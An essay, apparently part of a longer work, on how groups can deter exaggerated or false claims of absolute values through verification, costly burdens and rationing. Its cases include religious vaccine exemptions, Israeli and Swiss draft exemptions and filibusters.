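A group can remove the incentive to exaggerate by investigating claims before acting on them and disregarding the false ones. Someone who makes a false claim then gets the same decision she would have got by being honest. But investigations take time and money, so the group must choose which claims to check. Erlanson and Kleiner (2020) work out the best way to do this in *Costly verification in collective decisions*, for a group that must accept or reject a project and whose members can't make payments to each other.

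Under their rule, each member can either cast a plain vote, which counts for a fixed amount, or claim a specific gain or loss. A claim counts for the amount stated minus the cost of checking it. The group adds up the votes and claims, and checks a claim only if it is decisive, meaning that the claimant gets her way and wouldn't have with a plain vote.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check costs 1 and plain votes count +2 or −2. Ann and Ben vote for a road and Carla votes against it, so the sum is +2 and the group would build the road. If Carla instead claims a loss of 9, her claim counts −8, the sum falls to −4 and the road is blocked. Her claim changed the result, so the group checks it. If she would really lose 9, the road stays blocked. If she would lose only 2, the group builds it, as it would have after an honest vote.

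Smaller claims don't help her. A claim of −2.5 counts as −1.5, which carries less weight than a plain vote. A claim of −4 counts as −3, which leaves the sum at +1, so the group builds the road without checking anything.

The right weight for a plain vote depends on how much a check costs. For a group of two, Erlanson and Kleiner show that the average weight of an opponent's ballot should equal the average opponent's loss. Suppose half of opponents would lose 1 and half would lose 9, so the average loss is 5. If a check costs 1, a claim from someone who would lose 9 counts for 8, and a plain vote should count for 2. If a check costs 4, the same claim counts for only 5, and so should a plain vote. Nobody then gains by making a claim, so the group again ignores intensity.

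The rule protects the group against only one liar at a time. Suppose three members support the road and two oppose it, and each opponent would lose 2. With plain votes the sum is 6 − 4 = +2. If both opponents claim a loss of 9, the sum is 6 − 16 = −10. Replacing either claim with a plain vote would still leave −4, so neither claim is decisive and the group checks neither. Erlanson and Kleiner prove that honesty is a best response when the others are honest, but this doesn't protect the group if the opponents all belong to one congregation and have talked beforehand.

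Mistakes in checking cause further trouble. A member who lies in a decisive claim loses nothing if the group catches her, since she would have lost the decision anyway, and she wins if it doesn't. The group therefore has to check some claims that made no difference, so that a liar risks losing a decision she would have won honestly. It also has to limit how much any claim can achieve. If checks catch a share $p$ of lies, then

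$$\text{chance of winning with a strong claim} \leq \frac{\text{chance of winning with a plain vote}}{1-p}$$

Suppose an opponent who casts a plain vote has a 30% chance of stopping a project. If checks catch half of all lies, a claim that a valley is sacred can raise that chance to at most 60% without rewarding lies. If checks catch only a tenth of lies, the limit is 33%, so calling the valley sacred can hardly count for more than voting no.

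The group must also keep checking even if it never finds a liar. If everyone responds to the rule as the theory predicts, every check confirms the claim and looks like a waste of money, but people would start lying if the checks stopped.

### Facts that bear on a sacred value

Erlanson and Kleiner say their model suits private information based on "hard facts". One of their examples is a company that claims a merger would make it more efficient, where the European Commission can examine the company's documents and economic data. They contrast such information with private information about preferences, which is closer to what people claim when they call something sacred.

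Carla's neighbours can't measure what the valley means to her, but they can look for facts that tend to go with sincere belief. They can ask whether she tended the graves before anyone proposed a road, whether she belongs to a community that reveres the place, whether she has objected to similar projects that didn't affect her own house, and whether she has turned down money or given something up for the valley.

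Each of these questions can mislead. A recent convert has no history to point to, and someone whose sacred value has never been threatened has had no occasion to make sacrifices for it. Ruth would do well on every question, yet she sold her family's graves when her son needed an operation. Such facts are better evidence of what a person believes now than of how she would respond to a large offer.

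### Courts and draft boards

American courts ask whether a person sincerely holds a religious belief, but not whether the belief is true. The Supreme Court set this rule in 1944 in *United States v. Ballard*, in which leaders of the "I AM" movement were charged with fraud for raising money by claiming, among other things, that they could heal the sick. Justice Robert Jackson objected that the two questions are hard to separate, because people judge whether someone believes a claim partly by how believable they find it themselves.

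The Supreme Court took a similar approach to conscientious objectors in *United States v. Seeger* (1965). Daniel Seeger would not say that he believed in God, and the draft law required belief in a "Supreme Being" for exemption. The Court ruled that a sincere belief qualifies if it occupies the same place in a person's life as belief in God does in an orthodox believer's. The ruling widened the exemption and made draft boards rely more on judging sincerity, since they could no longer reject applicants for having an unusual creed.

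A Selective Service form asked objectors to describe the conduct that best showed how consistent and deep their convictions were, and to say whether they had expressed those convictions in public. Draft boards could reject a claim for inconsistency. In *Witmer v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld a board's refusal to exempt a man who had earlier sought a deferment as a farmer and promised that his crops would help the war effort.

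### Religious exemptions from vaccination

Employers also had to judge sincerity when they mandated COVID-19 vaccination, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act requires them to accommodate employees' religious practices unless this would cause undue hardship. Some used questionnaires to check whether objectors were consistent. In 2021 Conway Regional Health System in Arkansas asked staff who objected to the use of fetal cell lines to confirm that they also avoided a list of common medicines, including Tylenol and aspirin.

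Such inconsistencies do not necessarily defeat a claim in court. Jeanette Diaz, a Catholic employee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, objected to vaccines connected to aborted fetuses. The bank had evidence that she took medicines without checking whether they had the same connection, and her pastor had refused to sign her exemption letter, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Second Circuit Clarifies Standards for Religious Accommodations in Employment Cases* (2026). An appeals court ruled in 2025 that a jury could still believe her. The judges pointed out that the Catholic Church considered Martin Luther a heretic, though nobody doubts his sincerity, JURIST's *US federal court opens door for employees’ ‘religious accommodation’ vaccination suit* (2025) reports.

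Diaz's colleague Lori Gardner-Alfred said that she belonged to the Temple of the Healing Spirit, attended its services online and opposed Western medicine. She lost because the court found her evidence of participation so contradictory and incomplete that no reasonable jury could believe her, according to the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Religious Accommodations Under Title VII* (2026). Her case depended on whether certain events had happened, such as her attending services. Diaz's lapses showed only that she might not live up to her beliefs, and American judges tolerate a good deal of that. In a 2024 case about a security officer's beard, a judge refused to infer insincerity from the officer's having cut it before, and quoted a question from an earlier opinion about where religion would be without its "backsliders, penitents, and prodigal sons".

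These rulings are weak evidence about how many claims are sincere, because most decide only whether an employee's case can proceed. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit revived the claim of an employee named Wright. By the court's account, Honeywell had fired him after finding no religious belief in his request "beyond freedom of choice". The judges said that sincerity is largely a matter of individual credibility, which a jury could weigh better than a court reading documents (quoted in 600 Camp's *Vaccine Beliefs*).

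Courts have found it harder to agree on whether an objection is religious. Many employees said that their body is a temple and that the vaccine would defile or harm it. The Third Circuit rejected a claim of this kind in 2024 as a medical opinion in religious language, while the Eighth Circuit let one proceed in 2025. The Fourth Circuit also let one proceed in 2026, by two votes to one, according to HR Dive. That year the Ninth Circuit let stand a ruling that one woman's objection to weekly nasal tests was "purely secular", although she had prayed about it. Eight judges dissented, according to The Employer Handbook's *If Prayer Isn’t Enough to Support a Religious Exemption Request, What Is?* (2026). All these employees could have been sincere, so a test of honesty would not have distinguished the claims that courts allowed from those they rejected.

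An employer can sometimes avoid disputing an employee's sincerity by showing that an exemption would cost too much. The producers of the television series *Run the World* won against an unvaccinated actress because a single COVID exposure could have shut down filming for ten days, at an estimated cost of $1.5 million to $3 million. The Supreme Court made this defence harder in 2023 by ruling in *Groff v. DeJoy* that the burden must be substantial for the employer's particular business.

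Kansas has gone further by requiring employers to grant religious exemptions from COVID vaccine mandates without inquiring into sincerity, so an employee there can get one just by stating a religious objection. The state's supreme court upheld the law by four votes to two in September 2025 (Religion Clause, 2025).

### Israeli checks on religious declarations

Israel drafts women but exempts those who declare before a rabbinical court that they eat only kosher food, don't travel on the Sabbath and can't serve for religious reasons. Other people can observe whether a woman meets the first two conditions, so investigators have firmer evidence to work with than an American employer does.

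Around 2010 the Israeli army said Facebook had helped it catch 1,000 women who had falsely declared themselves religious. Harkov's *IDF uses Facebook to catch 1,000 draft-dodging women* describes a supposedly observant woman who had posted a photograph of herself eating in a non-kosher restaurant. Investigators also invited women to parties on Friday nights, when the Sabbath has begun, and noted who accepted. *Israel army using Facebook to rumble draft-dodgers* (2010) reports that eight private companies were doing such investigations.

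But catching a woman in a lie often achieved nothing. The army had 60 days to challenge a declaration, after which it could revoke the exemption only if a criminal court convicted her. Ynetnews reports that police closed 90% of the cases the army referred to them. A woman could say that she had been religious when she signed. An older army directive, *מרמה בקבלת פטור או דחייה על-פי תצהיר* ("Fraud in obtaining an exemption or deferral by affidavit"), let suspects withdraw the declaration and enlist, usually without facing a criminal complaint. Yet only 1% of the women whom investigators had exposed agreed to report for service, according to Ynetnews. In Erlanson and Kleiner's model, someone caught lying loses the decision, whereas these women generally kept their exemption.

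In 2012 Israel's parliament voted to let a committee revoke falsely obtained military exemptions without a conviction, but it didn't approve the necessary regulations until 2018. Hiddush's *Thousands will no longer receive IDF exemptions for false religious claims* (2018) describes a committee of five, led by a judge and including members from the army and the Chief Rabbinate. Hiddush, an advocacy group, had petitioned the High Court to end the delay.

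Even so, the army approves nearly all requests. Women submitted 110,935 declarations between 2015 and 2020, according to figures the IDF (2021) released under Israel's freedom-of-information law. The army did not grant an exemption in 2,286 cases, or about 2%, including those of women who changed their minds and asked to serve. Only 36 women appealed, and 15 of them had won by the time the IDF released the figures.

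The army approved 98% of the declarations, though it doesn't believe that nearly all the women were honest. Ynetnews cites an official estimate that at least 8% of them lied, and Hiddush cites army figures of 10% to 25%, which include women who stopped being observant after they got the exemption. If 8% of the declarations from 2015 to 2020 were false, the army turned away at most about a quarter of the women who lied, and if 25% were false, it turned away less than a tenth.

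Those estimates could be wrong, but there is something to compare them with. The Forward's *Abuse of IDF Exemptions Questioned* describes a growing gap between the size of Israel's Orthodox population and the number of women who receive religious exemptions. The gap doesn't show whether any particular woman is sincere, so the army would still have to investigate individuals.

The army seems to have had more success when the exemption depended on an activity. Men could postpone service if they studied in a yeshiva, a religious college, for 45 hours a week. JTA reports that the army revoked the exemptions of some 4,000 men who weren't doing so or were living secular lives. Some appealed with proof that they were studying, which is much easier to provide than proof of piety.

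### Governments judging each other's claims

The political scientist Mareike Kleine argued in 2013 that when a European Union government says its voters will never accept a new law, the other governments often accommodate it to preserve cooperation, even when they could outvote it. This gives every government a reason to exaggerate the pressure it faces at home. In Kleine's account, governments deal with this by letting the one that holds the rotating presidency of the Council, where national ministers meet, judge whether the pressure is real.

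Domestic pressure is easier to investigate than conscience, since strikes and parliamentary votes are public. The government holding the presidency also has some reason to be fair, because another government will soon take over and judge its claims. But it has a stake in many disputes, and other governments have less reason to trust it in those. A government that had stirred up its own voters to get a better deal, like Schelling's union leaders, would also pass the test, because the pressure would be real.

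### How well people detect lies

Interviewers may be worse than they believe at judging a claimant's sincerity by listening to her. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Bond and DePaulo combined 206 studies of how well people distinguish lies from truths without special aids. On average, people were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

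A board with that level of skill would wrongly reject many honest claimants. If it interviewed 1,000 claimants, of whom 200 were lying, it would reject 94 liars and 312 honest people, so about three-quarters of those it rejected would be honest. A liar would have a 53% chance of approval, compared with 61% for an honest claimant, and would have little reason to fear the interview.

Most of those studies asked people to judge strangers from a short recording or conversation, whereas a board can ask questions and call witnesses. Some methods improve accuracy. In a 2006 experiment by Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues, police trainees questioned people about a mock theft. Those trained to hold back the evidence until the suspect had given an account it might contradict judged correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. Verschuere and colleagues reported in 2023 that people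 judged better when they considered only how detailed a statement was, and were right 59% to 79% of the time across several experiments.

Both methods suit claims about events. An interviewer who knows that a woman accepted a Friday-night invitation can ask how she spends her Sabbaths before mentioning it. Someone who says that the valley is beyond price may have no event to describe, and even the best-informed interviewer may have no evidence that could contradict the claim. David, who came to believe his own speeches, wouldn't be lying. The same difficulty applies to machines that look for signs of deception.

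### Objections to judging sincerity

Jackson's worry about believable beliefs implies that inquiries will favour familiar faiths. A judge who has known Catholics all his life may find Diaz easier to believe than the plaintiff in the Eighth Circuit case, who cited "the energetic connectedness of the universe". Nathan Chapman, a legal scholar who defended sincerity tests in 2017, argued that officials can judge whether people are honest without judging whether their beliefs are accurate or plausible. The Eighth Circuit's decision partly supports him, since the court let the plaintiff's claim proceed although she belonged to no particular religion. But the rule limits only the reasons judges may give, and it can't stop a juror from finding a strange belief harder to credit.

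Familiarity with a religion can also lead officials to doubt sincere believers. In a dispute reported by Israel National News, recruitment officers accused a young woman of faking her faith because they considered her online photographs immodest. Her lawyer objected that staff with no knowledge of the Torah had decided the matter after a brief interview. The Israeli committee's rabbinical members may reduce such errors, but they may also expect everyone to practice as they do.

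Articulate people also have an advantage. Two nurses can have the same conviction, but the one who explains how it follows from her faith is more likely to get an exemption. The Seventh Circuit tried to limit this advantage in 2024 by telling lower courts not to scrutinize how such requests are composed, at least early in a case. But accepting almost any wording also helps people who copy the language without holding the belief. The Third Circuit warned of a "blanket privilege" for anyone who invokes scripture, and the dissenting judge in the 2026 Fourth Circuit case feared limitless exemptions, according to ReligiousLiberty.TV's *Fourth Circuit Reinstates Religious Discrimination Claim Over COVID-19 Vaccine Mandate* (2026).

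Inquiries are also intrusive. Erlanson and Kleiner assume that a check does not burden the claimant. That is reasonable when the Commission reads a company's accounts, but not when a detective follows a young woman on the Sabbath. If she could avoid being followed only by giving up her claim, the check would deter honest people who value their privacy. Hiddush answers that false exemptions are unfair to those who serve. Checking only decisive claims would spare some people, but every successful request for a draft exemption is decisive for the person who makes it. The IDF said in its 2021 release that the Israeli state had since decided to stop using private investigators in these cases.

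Coaching may be the hardest problem to solve, since claimants learn what inquirers look for. Shomrim's *An Industry of Fake Mental Health Exemptions from Army Service is Flourishing* describes intermediaries who prepare ultra-Orthodox men for psychiatric assessments and provide invented diagnoses. Religious declarations would be easier to coach, because the law lists what the applicant has to say. But a claim made with help can still be true. Shomrim's *More Religious Israeli Women Are Enlisting* reports that buses took pupils from a religious girls' school to the rabbinical courts to sign their declarations, and many of those pupils were presumably as observant as they said.

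Inquirers can respond by relying less on what claimants say and more on what they did before they had anything to gain. A coach needs only an afternoon to teach a claimant to talk about the Sabbath, but can't supply neighbours who saw her keep it for ten years. This check works best against people who decide to lie at the last minute. Those who know years in advance that the draft is coming can start building a record, although they would then have to keep the Sabbath for years to get the exemption.

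## Making absolute claims costly

Institutions can attach a burden to a claim, grant the claim to anyone who accepts the burden, and let people sort themselves. For example, if a woman who found the Sabbath tedious had to keep it for ten years to avoid the draft, she would probably rather serve, and nobody would need to ask what she believed.

Economists call such a burden an ordeal. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, applied the idea to welfare programmes, which attract some people who hardly need them. Eyal and Herlitz repeat their example, in which one applicant would gain 100 units of well-being from a payment and another only 10. If applying lowers each one's well-being by 11 units, the second stays away and the first still gains 89.

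Nobody receives those 11 units, which is why Zeckhauser, in *Strategic Sorting*, counts ordeals as a deadweight loss. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how many impostors there are. If each payment costs taxpayers 50, a payment to an impostor wastes 40. The ordeal makes 100 genuine applicants lose 1,100 between them, so it is worthwhile only if it keeps out at least 28 impostors. Like checks on claims, the ordeal has to continue even after the impostors have gone.

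Requiring time has an advantage over charging a fee, because people differ in wealth but have the same number of days in a year. Suppose a sincere objector to military service has $2,000 in savings, while the parents of a man with no moral objection would pay $6,000 to keep him out of the army. A fee of up to $2,000 exempts both men, a fee between $2,000 and $6,000 exempts only the pretender, and a higher fee exempts neither. The state cannot set a fee that exempts only the objector, so it might ask for extra days of civilian service instead.

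As with any costly signal, the extra days must cost a pretender more than avoiding the army is worth to him, but must not cost a sincere objector more than it is worth to him. With invented numbers for three conscripts:

| Conscript | Value of avoiding the army | Cost of an extra day | Most extra days he would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere objector | 600 | 3 | 200 |
| Man who dislikes early mornings | 120 | 2 | 60 |
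| Medical student who gets a useful hospital post | 120 | 0.4 | 300 |

Any term from 61 to 200 extra days deters the second man but not the first. No term deters the medical student without also deterring the objector, because the student hardly minds the extra days. But the state could refuse to give him hospital work. He would then mind the extra days about as much as anyone else, and he too would accept no more than 60.

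### Objectors in West Germany and Switzerland

West Germany briefly imposed neither an inquiry nor a heavier burden on objectors. Until August 1977, they had to defend their convictions before examining boards. A new law then let most conscripts who had not yet begun their service refuse it by written declaration. Applications rose from about 40,000 in 1976 to about 70,000 in 1977. The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the law that December and struck it down in April 1978, ruling that the constitution exempts only people who object for reasons of conscience and that a bare declaration doesn't establish this. Applications fell back to about 40,000 in 1978.

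The yearly totals understate the law's effect because it applied for only four and a half months of 1977. If people applied at the 1976 rate during the rest of the year, the law roughly tripled monthly applications. Some people may have hurried to apply because they expected the court to intervene.

The court later accepted a compromise. Under a law that took effect in 1984, most applicants gave their reasons in writing instead of in person, but civilian service lasted a third longer than military service.

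Switzerland went further in April 2009 and stopped asking for reasons. Until then, an applicant had explained his motives in writing and then to a committee. Now he declares that military service conflicts with his conscience and agrees to serve one and a half times as many days as he still owes the army. The Swiss call this *Tatbeweis*, or proof by deed. The government expected no more than 2,500 applications a year. These are the actual figures from the Federal Office for Civilian Service, in ZIVI's *Statistik 2007*:

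| Year | Applications | Admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1,722 | 1,463 |
| 2008 | 1,948 | 1,632 |
| 2009 | 7,213 | 6,720 |

The committee rejected few people, and 87% of its decisions in 2008 were admissions, so most of the new applicants must have been men who would not have applied under the old system. Some presumably didn't want to lie to a committee. Others had real objections but doubted that they could explain them well enough, and many of these men sought a medical discharge instead, according to a review by the Swiss economics ministry (EVD), *Auswirkungen der Tatbeweislösung beim Zivildienst* (2012).

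The numbers are consistent with this. Between 2008 and 2011, yearly admissions to civilian service rose by about 3,000 while medical discharges fell by about 2,000. The ministry could not show that one caused the other. If one did, most of the additional objectors were men who would have left the army anyway, and the old inquiry had mainly led them to seek medical discharges instead.

There is also evidence that many of the new applicants were not acting from conscience. In 2011 army psychologists interviewed 452 recruits who had applied while already in training. They most often complained about military life, including their superiors and the quality of the training, and almost half mentioned the obligation to train for a higher rank. They mentioned their attitude to the army itself less often. But these recruits were a minority of all applicants, and men who applied before training more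 often gave a negative view of the army as a reason.

### How the Swiss burden worked

In February 2011 the Swiss government made civilian service less attractive without making it longer. It introduced a more complicated application with a four-week reflection period, halved the maximum expense allowance and restricted when and where men could serve. Admissions had been running at about 6,500 a year, and fell to 4,459 in the next twelve months. Of the 758 recruits who applied from that year's training schools, 31% stayed in the army.

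Many men who had been willing to serve 50% longer therefore gave up when the application became a nuisance. EVD points out that further obstacles would deter people whether or not they had a conflict of conscience, so the drop is not clear evidence that screening worked. Some recruits may also have changed their minds during the waiting period because their first weeks in uniform had been the worst.

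Admissions later recovered from this fall and reached a record 7,211 in 2025, according to ZIVI's *Faktenblatt* (2026). The men weren't escaping the burden either, since 98.3% of those who finished their obligation in 2024 had served every day they owed. We can infer only that several thousand men a year prefer the longer service. When the government proposed its latest reform, it conceded that some of them may have no conscientious objection and that no procedure could admit only those who do (Bundesrat's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Zivildienstgesetzes* (2025)).

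EVD took a different view of this uncertainty, arguing that accepting the longer service creates a presumption of conscience, so critics have no basis for complaining about abuse. This is legally tidy, but it settles by definition whether an objection is sincere. A man could agree to 122 extra days because he dislikes early mornings, without having a conscientious objection.

The price also fell the longer someone waited, because the multiplier applied only to the days he had left. The reform sets a minimum of 150 days:

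| Time of the switch | Army days left | Civilian days before the reform | Civilian days after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recruit school | 243 | 365 | 365 |
| After the second refresher course | 81 | 122 | 150 |
| After the fourth refresher course | 43 | 65 | 150 |

Before the reform, a soldier who had served all his days could avoid the army's annual shooting practice by becoming an objector, without owing any civilian service. The reform ends this. It also bars civilian posts that require medical training, which addresses the earlier example of the medical student. A doctor with a real objection can still serve in another field, so this restriction should deter tactical applicants more than sincere ones.

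The 150-day minimum is less precise. A soldier who comes to object after his fourth refresher course will owe 107 more days than if he stayed in the army, instead of 22 more, even though people's consciences do change. The rule is fair in terms of total service, since he would serve about 350 days, roughly as many as an objector who never joined the army. But when he decides whether to leave, he still faces a large increase in the days he has left to serve.

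Swiss voters approved the reform in June 2026 with 52.5% in favour, and the new rules should take effect in mid-2027, according to Le News' *Swiss vote to restrict civilian service alternative for young men* (2026). In a survey of 3,305 voters, gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Juni 2026* (2026) found that arguments about the army's long-term strength decided the result. Strengthening the army is a different aim from identifying sincere objectors, and people who pursue it may prefer a burden that deters sincere and insincere applicants alike. Priska Seiler Graf, who campaigned against the reform, expects many men to seek medical discharges instead (SRF's *Ja zu Zivildienstgesetz*).

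Announcing a heavier burden can also lead people to make claims sooner. Many Swiss men gained admission to civilian service in January 2011, just before stricter rules began. News' *Ansturm auf Zivildienst* reports that Austria has also had a rush to civilian service, which the responsible minister links to discussion of making it longer.

### Germany's new applications

Germany suspended conscription in 2011 but kept the right to register as an objector. Applicants send a CV and a detailed personal account of their reasons, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Kriegsdienstverweigerung* (2026). Nobody has to join the army or do civilian service in its place, so applying takes little more than the effort of writing the application, and it may protect the applicant if conscription returns.

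That protection has become more valuable. A German law in force since January 2026 requires 18-year-old men to answer a questionnaire about military service and provides for compulsory medical examinations for men born in 2008 or later. If too few people volunteer, parliament can vote to bring back a form of conscription. Applications for conscientious objector status rose from 3,879 in 2025 to 14,977 in the first nine months of 2026 (dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Zahl der Anträge auf Kriegsdienstverweigerung steigt deutlich* (2026)).

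The increase doesn't show that the new applicants are pretending. A pacifist who had no reason to apply in 2024 has one when the government asks whether he wants to be a soldier. Some of the rise may also be administrative. F-NEWS's *Anträge auf Kriegsdienstverweigerung mehr als verdreifacht* (2026) reports that officials can now forward certain applications without a prior medical examination. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Zahl der Kriegsdienstverweigerer geht weiter steil nach oben* (2026) reports that officials also return many applications as unusable, partly because false instructions circulate on social media.

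Deutschlandfunk's *Zahl der Kriegsdienstverweigerer steigt weiter* (2026) also reports that about 780 conscientious objectors withdrew their refusal in 2025, though Berliner Zeitung dates that figure to 2024. Berliner Zeitung links the withdrawals to Russia's war against Ukraine. A man who now wants to defend his country may have been sincere when he refused.

### School-vaccine exemptions

American states that require vaccinations for school have used much smaller burdens. Before 2011, a parent in Washington State could get an exemption by signing a form, which was sometimes easier than getting the child vaccinated or finding the records. The state then required most parents to also get a clinician's signature confirming that they had discussed the benefits and risks. Omer and colleagues estimated in 2018 that this change reduced exemptions by about 40%, or 2.9 percentage points.

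A parent who believes that vaccination is deeply wrong would probably sit through one appointment with a clinician to get an exemption. Many of the exemptions that disappeared must therefore have been claimed for convenience. But some parents may have arrived with a real objection and changed their minds after talking to the clinician. The fall in exemptions combines the two effects, and a state that only wanted more children vaccinated would have little reason to separate them.

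In 2016, California stopped allowing exemptions from school vaccine requirements for personal beliefs but kept them for medical reasons. Medical exemptions among children starting kindergarten rose from about 0.2% to 0.7% within two years. Total exemptions still fell, because about 2.4% of kindergartners had personal-belief exemptions before the change. Some families may have had a medical reason all along and used the personal-belief form because it was simpler, while others found a doctor willing to grant a medical exemption. California tightened its supervision of medical exemptions in 2019.

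Vermont provides a closer test of whether people change the label on their objection. In 2016 it abolished its philosophical exemption and kept its religious one. Williams and colleagues reported in 2019 that the share of kindergartners with religious exemptions then rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. It is unlikely that so many parents became religious at once. Some might have had both kinds of objection and honestly ticked "philosophical" while that option existed, but the size of the increase suggests that many switched to the remaining exemption.

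Nationally, 3.6% of kindergartners had an exemption from at least one required vaccine in the 2024–25 school year, up from 3.3% the year before, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. As with the Swiss admissions, the total doesn't show how many families would have accepted a heavier burden.

### Making it costly to block a decision

Institutions can also make a veto harder to use. In the United States Senate, opponents of a bill once had to keep talking to delay it. Strom Thurmond spoke for more than 24 hours against a civil rights bill in 1957, and it passed anyway. Since the early 1970s the Senate has been able to turn to other business while a bill is blocked, so opponents usually need only to keep the other side from getting the 60 votes that would end debate. Many reformers want to bring back the speeches, hoping that senators would then obstruct only what they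 care about most.

The burden of a talking filibuster may not fall on the right people. Twenty opponents who each speak for four hours can fill more than three days, while the majority has to keep about 50 senators close by in case someone demands a quorum. A determined minority could therefore exhaust the majority with modest effort. Requiring opponents to keep 41 senators in the chamber would work better, because each of them would have to give up time to maintain the blockade.

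At the United Nations, the burden of casting a veto is having to face criticism. Since April 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of a veto in the Security Council to debate the matter, though the debate cannot reverse the veto. Russia and the United States have both used their vetoes several times since then, so governments will evidently bear the embarrassment when they care about the issue. It is difficult to say whether the rule has deterred any vetoes, because we don't observe the ones a government considered and decided against.

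In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) analyse escape clauses in trade agreements, which let a government suspend its commitments when an industry at home demands protection. A government can always claim that the pressure is irresistible. The European governments in Kleine's account investigate such claims, whereas Rosendorff and Milner argue that governments should bear a cost for using the clause.

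Suppose protecting an industry is worth 5 to a government in an ordinary year and 40 in a crisis, and the government would lose 30 by abandoning the whole agreement (these numbers are invented). If there is no penalty for using the escape clause, the government uses it every year. If the penalty is 35, a government in a crisis abandons the agreement instead, because it loses less that way. Any penalty above 5 and below 30 limits escape to crises and keeps the government in the agreement. The upper limit is what the government would lose by leaving, so it stays at 30 even if protection is worth more than 40 in a crisis. A committee that charges for conscience exemptions faces a similar limit, since members may leave if they find the charge too high.

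A government can also compensate its trading partners for an escape, for example by lowering tariffs on other goods, so the cost need not be a deadweight loss. The partners then have less reason to resent the escape, and the cost still discourages frivolous use.

### Objections to burdens

The most obvious complaint is that burdens punish the people they are supposed to protect. A pretender can avoid 122 extra days of civilian service by joining the army, but a sincere objector has to serve them. Those days are useful to others, which partly answers the complaint. Swiss objectors served almost 1.9 million days in 2025, just over half of them in social services. An inquiry into sincerity also burdens sincere people.

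The Swiss government also says that the extra days make civilian service about as demanding overall as military service. If so, the extra days don't punish objectors, but they also give a man with no objection no particular reason to choose the army, since he should find the two services about equally unpleasant. The longer civilian service has to be to deter him, the more it burdens sincere objectors, so a single multiplier can't fully deter false claims while keeping the two services equally demanding.

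Some absolutists object to the substitute service itself. Jehovah's Witnesses in several countries long went to prison rather than accept civilian service, because they regarded it as a substitute for the military service their faith forbade. A test that treats willingness to do civilian service as proof of conscience would have excluded some of the most committed objectors. Governments can offer work outside the conscription system, but they have to know in advance which alternatives a particular believer could accept.

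Another objection is that burdens measure endurance, which may have little to do with the moral importance of a claim. A healthy single man can spend an extra four months in a nursing home more easily than a man with a small child. Ruth might be unable to attend weeks of hearings about her family's graves because she has to look after her son, while a retired neighbour who wants to protect the view from his house attends every one.

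Making the test harder doesn't necessarily help. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, a field experiment on cash transfers in Indonesia, found that requiring people to apply could improve targeting, but that small increases in the burden mostly made applying harder without improving targeting further. By its estimates, waiting times would have to triple, to nine hours or more, to improve targeting detectably. The better reply to the objection is to choose a burden that pretenders mind more, as Switzerland does when it withdraws medical posts, and to make it lighter for people with less time or money. For instance, a counselling appointment by telephone still takes half an hour but doesn't require a car.

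The third difficulty arises when allies admire people for bearing the burden. If a tactical claimant would gain 40 from a veto but the required hearings would be a burden of 60, she should not claim it. But if her supporters' applause is worth 30 to her, the net burden is only 30 and she claims. A senator may enjoy speaking through the night for the same reason, and a government may gain support at home by defying the General Assembly. In a 2003 study of nineteenth-century American communes, Sosis and Bressler found that religious communes that demanded more sacrifices of their members tended to last longer. Groups may have good reasons to honour such sacrifices, but the honour makes the sacrifices less informative to an outsider.

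Raising the burden to 90 would offset the applause only if the applause didn't grow with it. An institution can do better by making the burden dull and private. Few people will cheer for someone who fills in forms at home, whereas a public hearing or a prison sentence can make her a hero. But privacy also hides the burden from anyone who doubts her, so the road builder would have to take the committee's word that she had carried it.

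## Rationing and pricing absolute claims

A burden deters false claims only if it is unpleasant. A group that makes many decisions can instead limit how many absolute claims each member may make. If Carla can call only two projects unacceptable this year and uses one claim on the sports pitch, she has one left for all the other projects. Using a claim reduces her influence over other decisions, which discourages exaggeration without requiring anyone to attend hearings.

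Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved that a rule of this kind can remove nearly all the harm from exaggeration. In their model, a group faces many independent decisions of the same type. Each person reports how they feel about every decision, and the reports must match the frequencies the group expects. Someone who feels strongly about a fifth of issues on average must report strong feelings on exactly a fifth of them.

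### Ten decisions and two claims

Suppose Ann and Carla disagree about ten projects. Each cares a lot about two, where getting her way is worth 9, and a little about the other eight, where it is worth 2. Neither knows which two matter most to the other. If they toss a coin for every project, each can expect 17, half the possible total of 34. Letting them claim strong feelings as often as they like changes nothing, because both would do so on all ten projects.

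Now give each of them exactly two absolute claims. If only one of them claims a project, she gets her way, and otherwise they toss a coin. There is a 20% chance that Ann has claimed any particular project. Carla therefore wins 90% of the time when she makes a claim ($0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5$) and 40% of the time when she doesn't ($0.8 \times 0.5$). A claim raises her chance by 50 percentage points wherever she uses it. That is worth 4.5 on a project she cares about a lot and only 1 on any other, so she does best to be honest. Each of them can now expect

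$$2 \times 9 \times 0.9 + 8 \times 2 \times 0.4 = 22.6$$

The impossibility theorem of Kikuchi and Koriyama doesn't rule this out, since it applies to decisions taken one at a time.

The general argument for honesty assumes that the group's rule is efficient. Suppose Carla could gain by swapping her reports on two projects. The swap wouldn't change how often she makes each kind of report, so on average it wouldn't affect anyone else. The group could then have built the swap into its rule and made Carla better off without making anyone else worse off. An efficient rule leaves no room for such an improvement, so Carla can't gain from the swap.

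The quota does force people to misreport sometimes. If each project has an independent 20% chance of mattering a lot to Carla, she will have exactly two such projects only about 30% of the time. When she has three, she must play one down, and when she has one, she must exaggerate another. On average she misreports about 10% of her values over ten decisions, 3% over 100 and 1% over 1,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of forced lies shrinks in this way, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of decisions. (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected one of the paper's definitions, but the main result survives.)

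Jackson and Sonnenschein's rule can also handle people who coordinate their lies, which Erlanson and Kleiner's checks could not. With three or more people, the rule tests whether several members' reports fit together more closely than independent reports should. If they do, it replaces those reports with random ones.

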